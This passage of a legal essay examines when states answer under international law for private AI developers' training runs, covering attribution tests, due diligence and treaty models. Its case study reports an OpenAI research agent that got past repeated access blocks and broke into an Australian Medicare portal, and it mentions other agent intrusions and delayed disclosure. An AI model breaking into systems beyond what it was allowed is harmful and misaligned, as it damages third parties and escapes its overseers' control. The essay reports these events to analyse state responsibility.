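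Supplying chips and electricity for a training run is roughly like supplying money and aircraft for an offensive. X cannot start the run without them and A could cut them off, but neither fact shows that A chose this run. The comparison is imperfect because a 10^26 run uses so much power for so long that its supplier is more likely to know about it than a government that supplies rifles is to know about a kidnapping. Even if A knew about the run, though, that would not show that A controlled it.

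The United States was responsible for its own support of the contras because it had a duty not to intervene in Nicaragua's affairs. The treaty between A and B contains no similar ban on helping a company.

### Tadić and the attempt to loosen the test

The United Nations' war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, for crimes in north-western Bosnia. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* describes the setting: the takeover of Prijedor and the attack on Kozarac in 1992, followed by the detention of non-Serb civilians.

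Some of the charges applied only if the war was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia. The ICTY (1999) considered this the same question as attribution, so it thought the same test should apply to both. It rejected the Nicaragua test as too strict for organized armed groups and required only "overall control". The state had to finance and equip the group and help plan and supervise its military operations, but did not have to direct each one. The ICTY found that Yugoslavia had such control.

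The International Court of Justice considered the same army in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims there in July 1995, according to Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007) in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*. The government in Belgrade had given the army substantial political, military and financial support, and had paid some of its officers' salaries. Bosnia asked the judges to use the ICTY's looser test.

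The International Court of Justice refused to use the overall control test to decide state responsibility. It reasoned that the ICTY tries individuals, so it had not needed to settle a rule about the responsibility of states. A state can also be involved enough in a war to make it international without being responsible for every act by the side it supports, so the two questions need not have the same test. The Court's main objection was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and that overall control would stretch the necessary connection between a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

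Applying the effective control test, the International Court of Justice found no proof that Belgrade had ordered or controlled the Srebrenica massacre. The evidence suggested that some members of the Bosnian Serb army's Main Staff had decided on it without instructions from Belgrade. The Court held Serbia responsible only for breaching separate duties, including its duty to prevent genocide.

Bosnia also argued that because genocide consists of many acts over time, the Court should judge control over the whole campaign. The Court disagreed, holding that the rules of attribution do not change with the nature of the wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. The same strict test would therefore apply under an AI treaty, however dangerous the training run, unless the treaty specified otherwise.

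### The "public body" test in trade law

Trade law has a different test, which produced the best-known ruling on Chinese state-owned companies. Under the World Trade Organization's subsidies agreement, cheap materials or loans can count as a subsidy if they come from "a government or any public body". Countries importing the subsidized goods may then impose duties to offset the advantage. In 2008 the US Commerce Department imposed such duties on Chinese steel pipe, tyres and woven sacks. It treated the manufacturers' suppliers of steel and other materials as public bodies, mainly because the Chinese government owned most of the suppliers' shares.

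China challenged the duties, and in March 2011 the organization's Appellate Body ruled that majority state ownership alone does not make a company a public body. A public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. Government ownership and "meaningful control" of the company can both be evidence of that authority. The Appellate Body still accepted the department's finding that state-owned banks were public bodies, for which the department had more evidence, including a Chinese law requiring banks to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy. In 2012 the department followed up with two memoranda on how the Chinese state and the Communist Party influence companies.

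This test is closer to article 5, which the Appellate Body cited in support, than to article 8. It concerns what kind of body a company is, so investigators do not need to find a state order behind each sale. Party committees, state appointments and industrial plans are therefore more useful as evidence than they would be under an effective control test.

The consequences are narrower, however. If X were a public body, B could treat cheap computing that X sold to A's exporters as a possible subsidy, but X's status as a public body would not make its training run an act of A.

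Another part of the subsidies agreement covers private companies when a government "entrusts or directs" them to provide a subsidy. In 2005, ruling on American duties on memory chips from the South Korean company Hynix, the Appellate Body held that this requires more than encouragement. A hint would therefore probably not be enough even in trade law, although the Appellate Body did let investigators build a case from many pieces of circumstantial evidence.

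### Conduct that a state adopts afterwards

Article 11 covers conduct that was not the state's at the time but that the state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. The main example began on 4 November 1979, when militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Röling (1980) calls these events clear and undisputed in *Aspects of the Case concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff*.

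In *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial seizure of the embassy as Iran's own act, although it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. Holding the embassy and the hostages became an act of the Iranian state when Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue in order to pressure the United States, and other Iranian authorities endorsed this.

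A state's adoption of a company's act must be clear and unequivocal, but it can be expressed through words or behaviour. Praise is not enough because, as the International Law Commission points out, governments often approve of something in a general sense without accepting responsibility for it. The article on adoption has no special rule for state-owned companies, so the same condition applies to them.

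A government can word its statements to distance itself from a private group's act. After a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called them a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied Argentina's charge that the government was complicit. The Commission still thought Israel might have adopted the capture, since Israel later put Eichmann on trial.

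If A congratulated X on its new model, that would only be approval. Buying the finished model would probably not be adoption either, because governments buy many products without taking responsibility for how companies made them. If B protested during the run and A announced that the run would continue in the interest of national security, the situation would look much more like Tehran. If A also ordered X to carry on, the rest of the run would be A's act under article 8 as well.

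### The four variants

In the table, X is a real company with its own managers and no statutory powers, and A has consistently denied any part in the run.

| Variant | Article 4: state organ | Article 5: governmental powers | Article 8: instructions, direction or control | Article 11: later adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A ministry ordered the run | Fails for X, though the order is A's act | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
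| 2. Officials hinted and supplied power and chips | Fails for X, though the hints and help are A's acts | Fails | Arguable, but probably fails | Fails |
| 3. Officials knew and did nothing | Fails for X, though the inaction is A's | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Officials did not know | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In variant 1, it is enough for B to show that A instructed X to carry out the run, even if A did not control X in general or supervise it. An order under the US Defense Production Act would be an especially clear instruction. A private word from a minister would have the same legal effect if B could prove it was an instruction.

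Variant 2 is less certain. B could point out that the Commission's commentary sometimes refers to private people acting at a state's "instigation", a looser word than "instructions". But article 8 does not use that word, and the Nicaragua judgment weighs strongly against treating money and supplies as control. B would have a better case if officials had also chosen the size of the run, set its timetable, received progress reports and decided whether it should continue, because they would then be controlling the run itself rather than supporting the company that carried it out.

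B might do better to complain directly about the government's hints and help. When officials guide a private company, even informally, the guidance is clearly an act of the state, so the only question is whether it breaks a rule. In 1988 a panel under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, considered the Japanese government's requests to chipmakers not to export below cost. The government had backed the requests by monitoring costs and prices, and the panel found that the resulting system unlawfully restricted exports, even though the requests were not binding.

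B's treaty prohibits training runs but does not mention encouraging them, and the general law does not fill this gap. Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping *another state* to do wrong, but no matching rule covers helping a company. A could therefore supply the power and chips for a run that it would not be allowed to carry out itself, and B might have no claim over that help.

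In variants 3 and 4, the run remains X's own act, and any claim that A should have stopped it is a separate one.

Premise 3 of the deniability argument, that B must prove that the government directed the run, is wrong as a general statement. Even without giving an order, a state can be responsible because the company is completely dependent on it, is using governmental powers, is under its effective control or did something that the state later adopted. But the premise is close to correct for today's frontier developers. They have their own managers and mostly do commercial work, so B would usually have to prove that A had ordered, directed or controlled the particular run. The other grounds would matter more if governments took over developers, gave them public powers or openly defended a forbidden run.

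### Are the control tests out of date?

Some scholars think these rules suit a world in which governments did their own work. In *Are Control Tests Fit for the Future?* (2014), Kristen Boon argued that attribution has not kept up with the growing role of private actors, so states do not answer for some of what those actors do on their behalf. Jennifer Maddocks took up a similar problem in a 2019 article on governments that outsource their functions in armed conflict.

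Article 5 was partly meant to deal with privatization, but it covers only powers that national law confers. Governments often outsource by contract instead. If a ministry paid a developer to select military targets with AI, it would be odd if the state's responsibility depended on whether a statute mentioned the company. Article 8 might not apply either, unless officials had directed the particular choice of target. The strict test can also reward careless supervision, because a government that knows less about a contractor's operations and interferes less is harder to hold responsible for them.

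The effective control test also has critics. Antonio Cassese, a judge in the Tadić appeal, argued in 2007 that the International Court of Justice had not shown that the test was based on the practice of states and courts. According to the summary in *Bosnian genocide case*, a dissenting judge of the Court considered the test unsuitable for international crimes that a state and a group commit with a common purpose.

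Defenders of the strict test mainly reply that looser tests would make states answer for conduct they do not control. The contras, for example, kept fighting after Washington cut off their military aid. A state may also have no lawful way to dictate what a private company does, and a rule that ignored this would give governments a reason to bring companies under much closer control. Defenders can add that the strict test still limits what governments can do through private groups. The United States was responsible for supporting the contras, and Serbia for failing to prevent genocide, although neither was responsible for the killings themselves.

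The critics' case seems strongest for companies that do a government's work, such as analysing intelligence or choosing targets. It is weaker for a company that trains a model to sell to the public. The ICTY's looser test, overall control, requires more than financing and equipping a group, so in variant 2 B would still have to show that A's officials had helped plan and supervise X's training runs. The test would help B mainly if officials were closely involved in X's research programme but had not directed this run.

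A test loose enough to cover hints, chips and a power connection would also cover much ordinary industrial policy. Governments that subsidize data centres for dozens of companies would then be responsible for training runs they had no say in. The United States and China both support their AI industries this way, so neither is likely to accept the test.

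## What a state owes when a company acts on its own

State A can break international law without ordering Firm X to do anything, if A had a duty to stop X and made no reasonable effort to do so. This is the duty of due diligence. (Businesses use the same phrase for the checks a buyer makes before a takeover, which is unrelated.)

Due diligence requires a state to try, but not to succeed. A state that passes sensible laws and enforces them has met this duty, even if a determined company gets around them, but one that never tries may be in breach. The state is responsible for its own conduct, so nobody has to show that the company was acting for it. Iran was responsible on this basis for failing to protect the American embassy in Tehran.

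Premise 2 of the deniability argument holds that a company's act is a breach only if it counts as the state's act. That may be literally true, but the argument needs the stronger claim that a state cannot be in breach at all unless the company's act counts as its own. The stronger claim is false wherever the state owes due diligence. In those cases, B has to show what A knew or should have known and what A did about it, rather than find a secret order. Some of this evidence is public, such as whether A has a law on training runs.

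### How courts developed the duty

The duty dates back to at least 1872, when an arbitration tribunal held Britain responsible for failing to use due diligence to stop private shipyards from supplying warships to the Confederacy during the American Civil War.

The classic case on cross-border pollution involved a private company. In the 1920s and 1930s, its smelter at Trail, British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also imposed a permanent regime of emission limits and measuring instruments on the smelter.

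Trail Smelter is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for earlier damage and to arbitrate the rest, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether Canada had been careless.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in the Corfu Channel case the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about the minefield and did not warn the ships. The Court inferred this knowledge from circumstantial evidence that Albania kept a close watch on that coast and from expert reports that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. Albania's control of the territory did not prove knowledge by itself, but it made direct proof hard for Britain to get, so the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely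 on inference. The Court based its ruling partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

Pulp Mills, decided in 2010, was about how a state regulates a company. Uruguay had authorized two mills on a river it shares with Argentina, and a Finnish company, Botnia, built one of them. The Court held that Uruguay had broken a 1975 treaty by authorizing the mills before properly notifying the river's joint commission. But Argentina failed to prove that the mill had caused harmful pollution or that Uruguay had supervised it carelessly. Argentina won a declaration of the breach, and the mill stayed open. The case suggests that a state's failure to notify is much easier to prove than careless supervision.

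### What the 2025 climate opinion says about private emitters

On 23 July 2025 the Court gave a unanimous advisory opinion on states' duties on climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one is the Court's fullest recent statement on what a state owes when private companies cause most of the harm. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025) collects the relevant passages. The Court made four main points about private emitters:

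- States' obligations extend to the actions and omissions of non-state actors within their jurisdiction or effective control.
- Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, requires due diligence in taking domestic measures, including measures on private activities.
- Under customary law, which binds states without a treaty, a state's rules must regulate "public and private operators" and come with effective enforcement and monitoring.
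- A state may be responsible for "not taking the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private emissions.

The wrongful act in the last case is the state's failure to regulate, so the Court did not need to attribute the emissions to the state. The Court also said that a state might fail in its duty by licensing fossil fuel exploration or granting subsidies.

The Court did not find that companies have climate obligations of their own, and it gave little detail on which laws a state must pass. Three weeks earlier, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had been more specific, calling for compulsory disclosure of emissions and closer supervision of the companies whose activities create the greatest risks. A similar approach to AI would concentrate on the few frontier developers.

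### What counts as a reasonable effort

In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. The second condition matters because a government could otherwise avoid the duty by not asking about the risk. Corfu Channel is less demanding of governments, because the Court found that Albania actually knew about the mines in its waters.

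In the Bosnian case the Court also judged Serbia by its ability to influence the people likely to commit the crime. A government that approves a data centre's permits and can cut off its power has a good deal of influence. It cannot use gaps in its own law as an excuse, since domestic law does not justify breaking a treaty. A small country with few AI experts would owe less than the United States or China.

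In the climate opinion, the Court considered the probability of harm together with its severity. A small chance of an enormous disaster may therefore require more care than a minor harm that is almost certain. The Court described the standard for climate as stringent.

Foster's *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* sets out the usual formula for regulation and monitoring. Under it, a state needs a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make that system work, so a statute that nobody enforces is not enough.

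No court has applied this due diligence formula to AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, suggests what it might involve. The report identifies gaps in regulation, including the absence of statutory powers of access to models, controls on training and internal use, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. These measures would be sensible ways to meet a duty of due diligence, but that falls well short of showing that international law already requires them.

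### One general duty or many specific ones

Courts have applied due diligence to mines, rivers, embassies, genocide and the climate. Lawyers disagree about whether these cases all apply one general rule or whether each depends on its own obligation.

The International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles leaves the standard of care to the particular obligation, which supports the view that international law has no free-standing duty of due diligence. Neil McDonald argued for that view in a 2019 article. Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias took a middle position on cyber operations in 2021, describing a patchwork of separate duties that together cover much of what a general duty would.

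Governments disagree about whether due diligence applies to harmful cyber operations from a state's territory. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have accepted that it does. The United States told the United Nations in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice needed to support a general obligation. In 2015 a UN group of experts, including Americans and Chinese, had agreed only to a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for such operations.

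The sceptics have the better case on AI for now. The climate opinion confirms a customary duty to prevent serious environmental harm, and Corfu Channel supports a duty to act on known threats to other states' rights. Neither establishes a duty to prevent every kind of harm software might cause abroad. A government relying on due diligence will probably have to name the right or obligation at stake.

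### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Some scholars think a suitable obligation already exists for the worst risks. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must regulate AI to reduce the threat of human extinction, even without a new treaty. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI may threaten human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the probability is not zero.
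2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay in preventing serious and irreversible harm. This is a general principle of international law, and it applies to AI.
3. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats, as well as to refrain from killing them.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

The evidence for step 1 includes a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. Their opinions are reason to investigate the risk, but they are only opinions. On climate, the Court could rely on decades of measurements and on a UN scientific panel whose main findings governments approve line by line. There is no equivalent authority on extinction from AI. Lesser harms are easier to foresee, especially since AI agents began breaking into outside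 computer systems in 2026.

Step 2 is more doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact content, and the United States has long resisted treating it as binding law. In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might help interpret the river treaty but refused to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. The climate opinion gives precaution a larger role within environmental law. Extending it to AI is a reasonable proposal, but no international court has done so.

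Step 3 is difficult in practice because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction, which makes them hard to apply to a model trained in California that endangers people in Shanghai. China has also signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty that protects the right to life.

The conclusion is vague because "regulate" could mean safety plans, licences, compulsory insurance or a ban on large training runs, and a government that chose any of these could claim to have complied. If the British committee's list were the legal minimum, Britain would not meet it. But a government that has done nothing could not easily use that vagueness as a defence.

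According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the Court said in its climate opinion that a state can be responsible without proof of causation, but that causation is essential to deciding what reparation it owes. A state could therefore be in breach for failing to regulate even if nobody could trace a particular disaster to that failure, but compensation would be much harder to get. Bosnia received none for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, because it had not shown that Serbian action would have averted the massacre. Better science may not settle these cases. According to another law firm, Slaughter and May, Judge Georg Nolte stressed in a separate declaration that science cannot determine how far a state acted wrongfully.

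The argument gives reasonable support to a modest duty on governments to find out what frontier developers on their territory are building and how it could go wrong. It gives little support to any particular limit, such as 10^26 operations.

### The Medicare breach of June 2026

The breach of an Australian government health portal is a useful test because a private American company caused real harm across a border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

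- **19 June, around 4–5 a.m. Australian time.** An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia.
- **By 12 August.** OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
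- **10 September.** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September.** Services Australia staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September.** Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability.

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public later in September, while attending the UN General Assembly.

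The agent got past repeated access blocks, according to the AI Incident Database. OpenAI told Services Australia that the model read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. The headline of Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) refers to three other government systems as potentially compromised.

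OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia, and its security team knew for at least 29 of those days. Prime Minister Albanese said this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

### What the United States could have owed Australia

There is no sign that the US government directed the agent, so Australia could complain only that the US failed to act. On the known facts, that complaint would probably fail.

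The main problem is knowledge, because no public evidence shows that American officials knew about the breach before Australia did. They did learn of a different one in July, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and someone alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about that incident. These events came too late to warn anyone about the 19 June breach, but by late July both governments had reason to ask OpenAI whether its agents had broken into anything else.

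If the United States had asked in mid-August, and OpenAI had answered fully, Australia could have received its warning about four weeks earlier. But OpenAI might not have answered voluntarily. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that the company failed to disclose another incident that year, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. A diligent government would therefore have needed the legal power to demand incident reports. California's 2025 AI law required developers to report some critical incidents to a state agency, but it mainly concerned deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Apparently no federal law would have required OpenAI to tell the federal government about the Medicare breach.

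Australia would face two more difficulties. The Trail Smelter tribunal required serious consequences, and the known damage here was small. The United States also does not accept a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Even under Australia's own published position on cyber operations, a state is expected to act only when it is aware of a wrongful act coming from its territory and able to stop it.

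Australia's best argument would be that the United States had a duty to warn it. Albania was responsible for its silence about the mines, whoever had laid them. If it turned out that an American agency had learned of the Medicare breach in August and said nothing while the portal was still vulnerable, Australia would have a much stronger case, but it would still have to show that the intrusion violated its rights.

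In practice Albanese took the complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that another OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, apologized to Australian members of parliament in October. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. New laws could follow from 2027 and might make OpenAI report to Australia sooner, but creating a duty for the United States would take an agreement between the two governments.

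### Firm X without an order

Due diligence helps B only if A has an obligation to B concerning X's training runs. General international law is a weak basis for such an obligation because a training run, unlike sulphur dioxide, does not itself damage anything in B.

B would do better to rely on the treaty, even though it has no clause on companies. B could argue that states must interpret treaties in light of their purpose, and that a limit on training is pointless if governments may ignore the companies that do most of it. The climate opinion supports this argument, because the Court applied Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement to private emitters. But that article expressly requires domestic measures, and A would reply that its treaty with B does not.

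If B wins that argument, variant 3 is fairly simple. A's officials knew about the run and did nothing, although they could have warned B, questioned X or threatened to revoke its permits. B still has to prove that they knew. This should usually be easier than proving that they ordered the run, because officials who know about a project tend to leave traces of it in ordinary files, and Corfu Channel allows some inference of knowledge. If A replied that it had no law under which to stop X, it would be close to admitting the breach.

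The same duty would help B in variant 2, because A could hardly claim to have made a reasonable effort to prevent a run that its own officials had encouraged and supplied with chips.

In variant 4, A's responsibility depends on why it did not know. If A required developers to report large runs, checked the reports and had penalties for lying, and X hid the run by disguising it as several smaller jobs, A has probably done what it owed. If A had no reporting rule and never asked, B can argue that a reasonable government would have known, since a run of this size needs a large data centre and A had promised B that no such run would start without notice. A's electricity records would have given it a reason to ask, though they could not have confirmed a training run, because a data centre serving millions of users can draw as much power as one training a model. A government that keeps its distance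 from a company is harder to hold responsible under the control tests, but doing so may breach its duty of due diligence.

B could also argue that the treaty's ban is a guarantee by A, because it covers runs that start "in either state" without specifying who starts them. The wording allows this reading, which would make A responsible in all four variants, even for a deception it had done everything reasonable to prevent. Governments seldom accept that responsibility for companies they do not control, so a tribunal would probably want clearer wording before concluding that A had accepted it.

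## Treaties and laws that make states answer for their companies

B needs so many arguments about A's duties because their treaty does not mention companies. A clause about them could have made most of those arguments unnecessary, because under article 55 of the International Law Commission's articles, any special rule that states agree on overrides the general rules on attribution.

A short phrase in a treaty can be enough to make a state answer for private conduct. The 1984 Convention against Torture covers pain that a person inflicts "at the instigation of or with the consent or acquiescence of" a public official. If the treaty between A and B included that phrase, A could be responsible for X's training run when its officials had dropped hints (variant 2) or had known about the run and said nothing (variant 3). B would still have to prove the hints or the knowledge.

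Other treaties deal with companies more fully. They offer three models: direct responsibility, sponsorship and a duty to legislate.

### Direct responsibility in outer space

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies as well. Their compromise became article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Under the article, states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including the activities of "non-governmental entities", which require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

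Lawyers disagree about how much responsibility Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty places on states. Bin Cheng, a leading space lawyer, argued in *Article VI of the 1967 Space Treaty Revisited* (1998) that a state must answer for private space activities as if they were its own. On a narrower reading, the state only has to make sure that its companies comply with the treaty. The treaty also does not define "national activities".

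In December 2021, China invoked article VI, under which states are responsible for what their companies do in space. In a note to the UN Secretary-General, it complained that two Starlink satellites owned by the American company SpaceX had come dangerously close to its space station on 1 July and 21 October, with three astronauts aboard each time. According to the note, one satellite had descended from about 555 km to about 382 km in the weeks before the encounter, and the other kept manoeuvring in ways that China could not predict. The station moved out of the way both times.

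The United States replied at the end of January 2022 and did not rely on SpaceX being a private company. American officials wrote that they had found no significant probability of a collision, that neither encounter met their criteria for an emergency warning, and that they knew of no earlier attempt by China to raise the matter. China's foreign ministry answered that Chinese officials had emailed the American side several times and received no reply.

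The exchange settled nothing, but it is encouraging for B because the two governments argued about distances, probabilities and emails rather than about whose satellites they were.

It would be harder to have the same argument about AI, because other countries can track a satellite with radar and telescopes but cannot watch a training run inside a closed building. Article VI determines only who answers for an activity, not what is forbidden, so China would also have needed a separate rule that the manoeuvres broke. The most obvious candidate, a duty to act with "due regard" for other states' interests, is vague. An AI treaty with a numerical limit would provide a clearer rule.

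### Sponsorship in deep-sea mining

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The sponsor is normally the company's state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. Each sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the convention's rules.

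Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, was sponsoring a company with foreign backers and worried that it could not afford to pay for an accident. At Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what sponsoring states are legally responsible for. The Tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber gave its advisory opinion on 1 February 2011.

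The Chamber held that a sponsor does not guarantee its company's behaviour. It has to use adequate means, make the best possible efforts and "do the utmost". This is due diligence, but the Chamber made it more specific than usual:

- The sponsor needs laws, regulations and administrative measures, and has to enforce them. A contract with the company is not a substitute.
- Some duties fall on the sponsor directly, such as taking a precautionary approach and giving victims a way to claim compensation in its courts.
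- Rich and poor sponsors generally owe the same care. Otherwise companies might register in "sponsoring States of convenience".

A company must pay for damage that its wrongful acts cause, but the sponsoring state must pay only if it failed in its duties and that failure caused the damage. If the state met its duties and the company has no money, the victims may get nothing. The Chamber acknowledged this gap but declined to make the state pay in such cases, and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

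B could face the same gap in variant 4. If A had good rules and enforced them, but X deceived it, A would owe B nothing, even though A's economy would have gained a stronger model. A trust fund would help little, because B wants the run stopped more than it wants money. It would be better to require A to halt the run and keep X from using the model, whether or not A was at fault.

Sponsorship also works best when a company needs something that only the system can provide. A mining company has a reason to apply because it wants a secure, exclusive claim to a stretch of seabed. Even that may not keep it in the system. In April 2025 The Metals Company, which has a subsidiary sponsored by Nauru, applied for a mining permit from the United States, which is not a party to the convention. An AI developer needs no exclusive title to anything, so it would have even less reason to seek a sponsor. Governments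 would have to make sponsorship a condition of access to something it does need, such as chips or customers.

### A duty to legislate

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states, and this must include "enacting penal legislation". Each state must also set up a national authority and tell the convention's international organization what laws it has passed.

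Security Council resolution 1540, from 2004, extended a similar duty to every UN member. States must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against the making or acquisition of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by non-state actors. The resolution binds even states that never signed the relevant treaties, and some governments objected that the Council was acting as a world legislature. A similar resolution on AI could extend a US-China agreement to other countries, but it could not replace one, because either government could veto it.

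If a treaty requires state A to pass a law by a deadline, state B can check whether A has done so before any company has done anything wrong. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and the detailed rules for industry came out at the end of 1999. Other parties could see that delay without sending inspectors.

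It is much harder to see whether a government enforces a good law than whether it has passed one. A state could pass a well-drafted law, give the agency responsible for enforcing it three employees and never bring a case.

### How AI treaty drafts treat companies

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit in the treaty between A and B. They call their text illustrative and say they are "not well-versed in international law".

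Private companies come under almost all of its main obligations:

- Article I: each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction.
- Article IV: each party agrees "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limit. It must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before they start, and must report and halt any forbidden run that it discovers.
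- Article VIII: each party prevents banned research "by any entity within its jurisdiction".
- Article IX: each party "creates or empowers a domestic agency", sets penalties that will deter researchers and changes its statutes as necessary.

This is mainly a duty to legislate. The commentary cites as precedents the American chemical weapons act of 1998 and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Companies would keep their data centres and chips, which would be monitored. The commentary suggests that if Washington had to take chips from their owners, it could use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes with compensation.

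A tribunal would probably read "prevents" and "not permit" as duties to try hard, not as guarantees that would make a state responsible for every forbidden run on its territory. The Seabed Disputes Chamber interpreted "ensure" this way, and the International Court of Justice interpreted the duty to prevent genocide similarly. The clause about discovered runs supports this reading, because it assumes that a company could start one without its government knowing. Negotiators who want a guarantee will have to write it explicitly.

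Two less obvious articles of the MIRI draft deal with deniability more effectively. Under article II, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so nobody has to prove what X or A intended. Under article XII, parties may take "Protective Actions" against "a State or other actor" as a last resort, up to military strikes on AI hardware. B could therefore act against X's run without showing that A was involved, which would remove most of the benefit of a false denial. But article XII would also allow B to bomb a private data centre in a country whose government had honestly tried to stop the run, which seems a very serious harm to risk in order to solve an attribution problem.

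*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, puts nearly the same duties on states but has looser rules for companies' medium-sized training runs. An international agency reviews each run, and the run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can ask for more time. In the version by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve the run in writing. A company in California would therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval to train a model far smaller than today's leading ones. The Senate seems very unlikely to agree to that soon.

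*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that comes closer to sponsorship. Government AI safety institutes would audit large models during development, and if an institute found an unacceptable risk, its state "should ensure" that development paused. States would bear "ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions", which is different from being responsible for whatever a company does. The paper also describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. In effect, countries would have a duty to legislate and would face a commercial penalty if they didn't.

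Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposes that countries regulate frontier developers through national law, with measures such as advance approval and reports on data centre use. An international AI agency would harmonize and monitor the countries' regulatory systems.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, instead proposes AI agents that refuse instructions that would break a designated treaty. It argues that these agents' actions should be attributable to the states that deploy them. But it deliberately leaves aside agents that private actors deploy, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

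None of these proposals clearly follows the Outer Space Treaty in making states responsible for their companies' training runs. This may be because they were written more to stop dangerous training than to decide who would be liable for it.

### The 10^26 rule under each model

The negotiators of the treaty between A and B could have written its 10^26 rule in three other ways:

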